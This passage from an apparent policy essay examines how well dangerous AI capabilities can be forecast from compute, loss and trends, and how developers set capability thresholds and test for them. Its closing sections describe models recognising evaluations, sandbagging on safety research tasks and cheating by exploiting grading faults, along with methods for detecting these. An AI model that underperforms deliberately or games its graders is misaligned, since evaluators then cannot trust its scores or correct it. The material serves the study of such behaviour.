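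Kaplan's additional measures are closer than loss to what people fear. A system that evades monitoring is dangerous at any loss, and one that greatly speeds up AI research can make every other limit harder to keep. But testers can apply these measures only once they have a working model. Compute and loss can help a developer decide whether to start or continue a training run, while the other measures can inform what the developer does with the resulting model.

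## Predicting when a given ability will appear

A limit on compute or loss can prevent a dangerous ability only if someone knows at roughly what level the ability appears. Predicting that level has been much harder than predicting loss, and researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the tests.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Jason Wei and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

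Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. When the researchers instead counted how many symbols had to change to correct GPT-3's sums, larger models improved gradually. They also found that smaller models got some sums right when the test was long enough to detect it.

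A hypothetical task with 50 steps shows the same effect. If the task succeeds only when every step does, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*^50.

| Success at each step | Average number of correct steps | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

From the first row to the last, the model gets only 10% more steps right, but its chance of completing the task rises more than a hundredfold. A tester who ran the weakest model 100 times would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

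Counting correct steps explains the jump, but success at the whole task still jumps. A program that completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a hospital's network has not broken in. The smoother metric is useful as a warning, because a developer who saw *p* rise from 0.90 to 0.95 could calculate the success rate for the whole task at 0.99. But the forecast of *p* has to be very precise. If the developer expects *p* to reach 0.98 and it reaches 0.97 or 0.99 instead, the success rate for the whole task will be 22% or 61% rather than the expected 36%.

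In most real tasks, a model can also fix its mistakes. Suppose a model still gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt but learns to notice and fix four in five of its errors. Its effective success rate per step rises to 98%, and its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 36%. A developer who tracked only first attempts at single steps would have had no warning of this improvement.

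### Why a better prediction can give a worse answer

Continuous metrics do not always make abilities predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied multiple-choice questions, which are among the simplest tests of a language model. They took five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, and 12 well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly a model's score correlated with its training compute. They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a mark:

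1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. The second stage left the ranking of models unchanged. At the third stage only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and at the fourth even fewer did. Using the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the options' shares, did not restore the high correlations.

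To forecast a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. On a question with four options, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 2% and each of the others 1%. The correct option then has 40% of the total probability given to the four options, and the model gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct option 4%, one tempting wrong option 5%, and the other two 0.5% each. The correct option is now twice as probable, so the loss on it has fallen. Its share is still 40%, but the model picks the tempting wrong option, which has 50%.

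Performance on single questions is the hardest to predict, because averaging over many questions partly cancels out the ups and downs. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work that found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks. But an average can hide the ability that matters. For example, a general science score might rise steadily while a model goes from failing to succeeding at one step in making a toxin.

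### Abilities that do appear suddenly

Some jumps remain whichever metric researchers use. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small language models made for research. They used ten copies of each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The copies started from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights.

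In one test, models had to continue a sequence they had already seen once. All ten copies of the 160-million-parameter model learned to do this, as did all ten of the 410-million-parameter model. At smaller sizes, some copies learned it and others of the same size never did. The copies that succeeded learned it at different points in training, on average earlier in larger models.

The probability a copy gave to the right token stayed very small for much of training and then jumped between one saved version and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot explain this jump. The researchers traced it to attention heads, the parts of a network that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. When they copied the attention patterns of a few heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, that version gained most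 of the ability.

Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each ability suddenly, because loss averages over thousands of abilities learned at different times. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed this explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). If they are right, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting when any one ability will appear.

The abilities in the Pythia study are very simple, and nobody has trained ten copies of a frontier model to see whether hacking skills also depend on the random seed. If they do, tests on smaller models could give a developer only the probability that the next model will have an ability. The uncertainty would be greatest near the size at which the ability first becomes possible, since well above that size nearly every copy learns it. A limit meant to stop just short of a dangerous ability would fall within this uncertain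 range.

### Warnings from inside the model

A developer who knows how an ability develops might be able to predict its appearance during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to recognize a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it the same way. Before a model can do this, it usually forms a "previous-token head", an attention head that attends to the previous token.

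Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training before induction appeared. The best rule based on the loss curve ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new models. The predicted interval contained the actual time in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

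Howe also tried to make the method fail. In a language where looking back one token is useful for other reasons, the previous-token head formed in ten models that could not learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm each time. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. Changing the learning rate or the batch size (how much text the model sees per step) more than doubled the warning period, so the fixed 975-step rule failed. A proportional rule worked better across 80 runs, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning came. That rule then succeeded in all five new runs.

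If the same proportion held in a frontier run and a dangerous ability was due on day 60, the warning would come on about day 50, early enough to pause the run. But Howe's results cover one ability in very small models, and researchers already knew which precursor to look for. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities. To measure false alarms, a frontier developer would also need a set of otherwise similar models that cannot learn the ability, and it has none. Howe suggests making such models, for example by removing the training data that the ability requires.

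### Forecasting benchmark scores from compute

Developers have had some success forecasting scores on whole benchmarks. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The average was predictable even though performance on some individual problems got worse with scale.

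At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a simple formula for benchmark accuracy *Q* at training compute *C*:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

*A* and α are constants that researchers fit separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose α is 0.3. Ten times the compute then halves −ln *Q*, and a model that starts at 1% accuracy improves like this:

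| Compute, relative to the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

At a tenth of the starting compute, accuracy would be 0.01%, which almost any test would record as zero. Under this formula, the ability therefore grows smoothly but still seems to appear suddenly.

The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula on the smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison of methods, forecasting the loss on the correct answers first, and then accuracy from that loss, produced errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first forecast carried over into the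 second. This is a problem for inferring abilities from a loss limit, which requires the second forecast.

However, Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because weaker results were too noisy. Their formula can therefore predict how fast an ability will grow once it is visible, but it is much less help in predicting when that will happen. The formula also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, were no better than chance at code and mathematics, however much compute they used. The experiments ended with pretraining, so they do not cover what reinforcement learning adds.

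In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues accounted for post-training by estimating how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the day. They collected results for about 7,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks and drew a curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall on or below. Then they tested whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models released in the next.

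For four of the six benchmarks it held well, with the share of models under the curve within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling. A second analysis estimated the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of the period:

| Benchmark | Earliest ceiling | Latest ceiling |
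|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

Part of this rise may come from longer training, since two models with 13 billion parameters can differ greatly in training compute. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the ceiling for mathematics rose at fixed compute, mainly among the models trained with the most compute. A regulator who used the early data to set a safe compute limit would have done reasonably well for knowledge but badly for mathematical reasoning, and would have discovered the error only when newer models exceeded the ceiling.

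### Trends over time and their breaks

Forecasters can also ignore compute, plot ability against release date, and extend the trend. This automatically accounts for improvements in training methods, as long as they continue at the same rate.

The rate of AI progress changed in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to data up to one date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A forecast made in mid-2024 by extending the older line would have underestimated progress by more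 each month.

A single straight line worked best for the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. There was also little data from before the reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that showed a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to grade.

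How fast the time horizon seems to grow depends heavily on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column projects each one forward from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes, to show when a model should reach a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast date for 40 hours |
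|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | June 2027 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | December 2026 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2026 |

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks of about that length. The forecast from the longest trend, which had the most data behind it, was therefore at least seven months too late.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had been timed with real people, and METR relied on estimates for the others.

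Even with perfect measurements, equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made growth look faster than the underlying gain in ability. This effect cannot explain the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

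### The case for a plateau

An exponential trend can also end, and data from before it ends may give no sign of this. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon at date t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow and h has reached half of L. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves this exponential unchanged. A ceiling of ten hours therefore fits early data about as well as one of 10,000. METR gives this ambiguity and the lack of any sign of slowing as reasons for not fitting a sigmoid to its results.

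*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) concludes that growth in AI capabilities has begun to slow. It fits a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about an hour and a half on METR's tasks, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly twice that, or three hours. The sigmoid fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison favoured the sigmoid because it was chosen to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which gives most weight to the newest models. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon.

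Later models soon passed that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had a horizon of almost five hours on the same tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

Ge and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on that curve. They suggest that a model's ability is the product of several technologies, such as pretraining and reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. They prove that if the inflection points are evenly spaced, this product grows roughly exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection point. Exponential growth then continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time to replace the old ones. This fits the history quite well, since reasoning models took over when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, and pretraining then picked up again in 2026. A long straight line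 on METR's chart would be evidence that breakthroughs have kept coming, which is a weaker reason for confidence in future growth than a law of growth would be. Ge and colleagues present their work as a warning that the forecasts are fragile, but they still call continued exponential growth plausible.

There was also a specific reason to expect a slowdown in 2026: developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but not once it used a large share. As of November, the reported doubling time of 3.6 months showed little sign of a slowdown. Planning a limit and then seeing progress plateau early is the less harmful mistake for a developer, because the limit would only be unnecessary.

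### How earlier forecasts turned out

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used a straight line to predict the leading model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then a sigmoid to predict its benchmark score from that rating. In tests on past data, the method's typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and for agents whose developers had worked hard to get the best performance from them.

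On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, Pimpale and colleagues expected simple agents to score 54% and the best agents 87%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about six points too high, while the forecast for simple agents was far too low, since Anthropic used a fairly simple scaffold. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they expected 55% for simple agents and 66% for the best. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved 76.5% by September 2025, though with ten attempts at each challenge. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new reasoning models and that their forecasts might be too low.

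Their forecast for research ability was less useful for setting limits because it was so uncertain. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026. The 95% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Forecasts based on judgement have also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

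This record covers a single period, in which progress sped up. Anybody who always predicts fast progress would have seemed accurate. The record therefore does not prove that company leaders have better judgement, but it suggests that somebody setting a limit should not treat the typical expert's date as cautious.

Sometimes a forecast cannot be scored because the test cannot reliably measure abilities at the predicted level. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle 16-hour tasks, based on the relation between general capability scores and time horizons. A month later, METR added an early version of the model to its results but noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

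### The jump in hacking ability

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known recent case of a dangerous ability arriving earlier than expected. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* checked that skill against public evidence by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The model was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, on which an equally capable model would have arrived in about November.

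The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and the evidence for a jump in that ability was much less clear. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that no good benchmark exists for the ability that worried people most, finding serious, previously unknown flaws in important software. He also notes that a straight line on a chart can accompany a huge jump in practical effect. In the 50-step task, for example, if *p* rises by the same amount with each new model, success at the whole task can still go from rare to usual within one or two releases.

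Government testers also had trouble keeping up. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, and the institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* later put another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, far above the old trend, which makes it less likely that the Mythos result was peculiar to one model or one company's methods.

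It is more doubtful that Mythos Preview broke the trend in general ability. *Claude Mythos #3*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that Mythos broke from earlier Anthropic models mainly because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and then moved narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees that the analysis means much. If Naam is right, a limit set on an index of general ability could have allowed a model whose hacking ability was more than half a year ahead of the trend.

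For somebody setting a limit, the size of the jump is more useful to know than its cause. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, a jump of seven months' progress multiplies them by about 2.8. A developer who had planned to stop three months of normal progress before a dangerous level would have passed that level in one release. Advancing in small steps is safe only if the steps are small in the abilities that matter, and a developer can be certain of a step's size only after taking it.

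### Which abilities at which loss

Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss, and this is broadly true of the abilities people worry about. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is a partial exception, but it was about the score on a programming test that smaller models could already partly pass. OpenAI also expected transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but "transformative" is too vague for anyone to say afterwards whether the prediction came true.

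The remark is compatible with a link between loss and ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. A developer could therefore test its existing models and chart the loss at which each ability appeared. But the chart would end at the lowest loss the developer had reached, and a change in the training data could make it wrong. Lourie and colleagues accept that the abilities may be hard to know in advance. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

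A developer could answer Yudkowsky by publishing forecasts before a training run, or depositing them with an outside evaluator. Each forecast would name an ability, a test for it, the amount of post-training and elicitation, and the probability that the ability will appear within a stated range of loss. The list would need to include abilities that current models lack entirely, and some that the developer expects the new model to lack too. Evaluators would then test saved versions of the model as its loss fell. If the developer made 20 forecasts with 80% confidence, about 16 should be correct. The ranges would also have to be narrower than anyone could get by extending the trend from earlier models.

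The worst forecasting errors for a limit are those where an ability appears at a higher loss than forecast, because the model then has it before the developer expected to stop. If none of the 20 abilities came early and the forecasts were independent, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such abilities come early. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 forecasts with none early, as with the oversight trials described earlier, but a frontier developer trains only a few large models a year.

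## Setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing for them

Because nobody can reliably forecast when a particular ability will appear, AI companies test each new model for dangerous abilities. The usual procedure has six steps, illustrated here with biological weapons:

1. The developer names a harm, such as an attack with a known pathogen that kills thousands of people.
2. It states an ability that would make the harm much more likely, such as guiding somebody with basic scientific training through making the pathogen. This is the capability threshold.
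3. It chooses tests to stand in for the ability, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Typical ones are questions about laboratory methods and harmless experiments that take similar skills.
4. It sets an alarm level on those tests, some way below the threshold.
5. It tests at fixed intervals or before each major release.
6. If a model reaches the alarm level, the developer tests it more thoroughly, then adds safeguards or stops.

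Not every company commits to all of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose published policies cover how often to test, eight that cover when to halt development, and seven that cover elicitation.

### Three developers' thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by who a model could help and what it could help them do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would result.

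| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helping such a person create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or producing one without human help |
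| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical capability level: helping actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None |

Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but laboratory tests can't measure it. Suppose ten groups will each attempt an attack over the next decade, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Testers can try to estimate the change from 1% to 3%, but estimating the number of groups is a job for intelligence agencies.

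The levels also trigger different actions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before releasing a High-level model and, for a Critical model, during development as well. Anthropic responds to CB-1 by filtering out dangerous requests and strengthening security against theft of the model. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes critical.

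All three companies had to act on their biological thresholds between May and August 2025. Anthropic added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent in July. Each said it had no definitive proof that its model had crossed the threshold and was acting as a precaution. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level.

### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

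Ability keeps growing while a developer tests and responds. If it doubles every *m* months, and up to *r* months can pass between a model reaching the alarm level and the safeguards being ready, ability can grow in the meantime by a factor of

2^(r/m)

The alarm level therefore has to be at least that factor below the threshold. A model might reach the alarm level the day after a test, so *r* includes the whole interval between tests, plus the time to test and respond. If tests are three months apart, each test takes two weeks, and safeguards take two and a half months to build, *r* is six months.

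| Doubling time, *m* | r = 1 month | r = 3 months | r = 6 months | r = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

The first two doubling times are the UK AI Security Institute's successive estimates for hacking, and the third is based on the recent growth in time horizons. Halving *m* squares the factor. If AI research sped up enough to halve a doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin for six months would therefore grow from 3.2 to 10.

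Suppose a developer decides that a time horizon of 100 hours is dangerous. With *m* at 3.6 and *r* at six, the alarm should be set at 32 hours, and it should be lower still to allow for measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that how one estimates the time people need for each task hardly affects doubling times but affects the horizons much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the developer chose 100 hours because of what a person can do in that time, allowing for this error lowers the alarm to about 14 hours.

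If we also allow for a jump seven months ahead of the trend, like the one in hacking ability in April 2026, the alarm level falls to less than four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in November 2025. The alarm would have been sounding for a year by the time the best models reached about 40 hours, which is still well short of the danger level. A developer would either have paid for safeguards throughout that year or learned to ignore the alarm.

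When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated an upper bound on what OpenAI's models could do within the next six months and asked whether that would be dangerous. If not, the developer need not test again for six months, provided that progress stays on trend.

Reducing *r* is the easier way to get a smaller margin, because developers control it. If safeguards are ready in advance and developers test monthly, with two weeks for each test, *r* is six weeks and the necessary margin is a factor of only 1.3. But testing more often may make the tests worse. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation, after finishing one round of tests three days late. At the current growth rate of time horizons, the three extra months multiply the necessary margin by 1.8.

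Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also mentioned a sixfold buffer, enough for about 2.6 doublings. A year later the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and judged the risk minimal because abilities were then growing fairly smoothly.

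### Thresholds that changed as models came closer

Developers have reworded their thresholds several times since 2025.

| Date | Change | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels and stopped tracking persuasion | To keep only levels tied to specific commitments, and to handle persuasion through other rules |
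| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry | Test results were ambiguous, governments were slow to act, and no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone |
| April 2026 | Anthropic specified that its AI research threshold means a doubling of progress in overall capabilities | Readers could have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity |
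| May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |

Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The complaint is fair about persuasion, which had its own High and Critical levels in OpenAI's first framework. Dropping the Low and Medium levels mattered less, because OpenAI had already allowed itself to release models at both.

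The change to Anthropic's higher biology threshold is harder to assess. In March 2025, a model met the threshold if it could substantially improve a moderately resourced state programme's weapons development. The current version, CB-2, requires a model to replace rare expert talent. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That level of ability comes close to the older threshold and may well exceed it.

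Anthropic's reason for the new wording is sensible. If a shortage of expert judgement is the main obstacle to making a novel weapon, a model that speeds up everything else adds less danger than the old wording implied. But when a company changes a definition just as its models approach the old threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. A developer could remove much of this suspicion by judging its next few models under both wordings and publishing both results.

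Companies can also change the safeguards required once a model crosses a threshold. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

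### When a model passes every test

If a model fails an easy test despite good elicitation, testers can conclude it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing proves much less, since knowing the textbook answers is only part of making a weapon. In explaining its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either.

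Tests of AI research ability were the next to stop being useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Lopsided uncertainty is a sign that a test is close to saturation. The test can still rule out that a model is weak, but it can't measure how strong the model is. On METR's older set of tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. METR reduced this to 2.3 times by raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

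In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

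These results suggest that models are further from replacing researchers than their coding ability implies, but they also point to two problems for testing. People have to grade open-ended work, and they are slower and less consistent than automatic graders. And if AI cannot design useful tests, people will have to keep writing harder ones at human speed while the models improve.

When test results are ambiguous, a developer's decision depends on where it places the burden of proof. Suppose that, based on the evidence, there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a crossing would add them, while one that requires a crossing to be more likely than not would wait. OpenAI applied the first, stricter rule to hacking in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It had rated earlier models, including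 GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Anthropic applied the stricter rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but has since relied on its best judgement for CB-2.

### Getting a model's best performance

A model can also score below an alarm level because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or using the best of several attempts. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can be likely to succeed at least once in many, so testers who allow only one attempt can badly underestimate it.

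Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of such effects in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they surveyed, including tools and better prompting, improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. One overlooked technique could therefore use up most of a sixfold buffer. Developers may also discover new techniques after testing ends.

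A score that is still rising when the model runs out of tokens is a sign of weak elicitation, because a larger allowance would have produced a higher score. METR checks for this before publishing a time horizon. It also looks for runs in which the model cheated, such as by exploiting a fault in the grading program, and human reviewers rescore them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. In biology, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will appear ignorant, so Anthropic also tests versions without that training.

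### Models that recognise a test

Better prompting does not help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is still learning to test for. To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognise them. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

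A model may recognise a test without underperforming on it, and testers can't tell from a low score alone why a model did badly. Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Testers would need to know whether such a model cannot do the work or will not do it.

To check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, testers can compare its results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that take the same skills. A model that plans experiments well for vaccines but badly for toxins may be holding back. Testers can also read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review what GPT-5 wrote while working. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though it found many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about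 anything that could make the results misleading.

Further training can reveal abilities that a model is hiding, even if its reasoning isn't honest. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained these models on a few good solutions without the password, which was often enough to restore the hidden ability. Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it improved the scores of some models that had been told to underperform.

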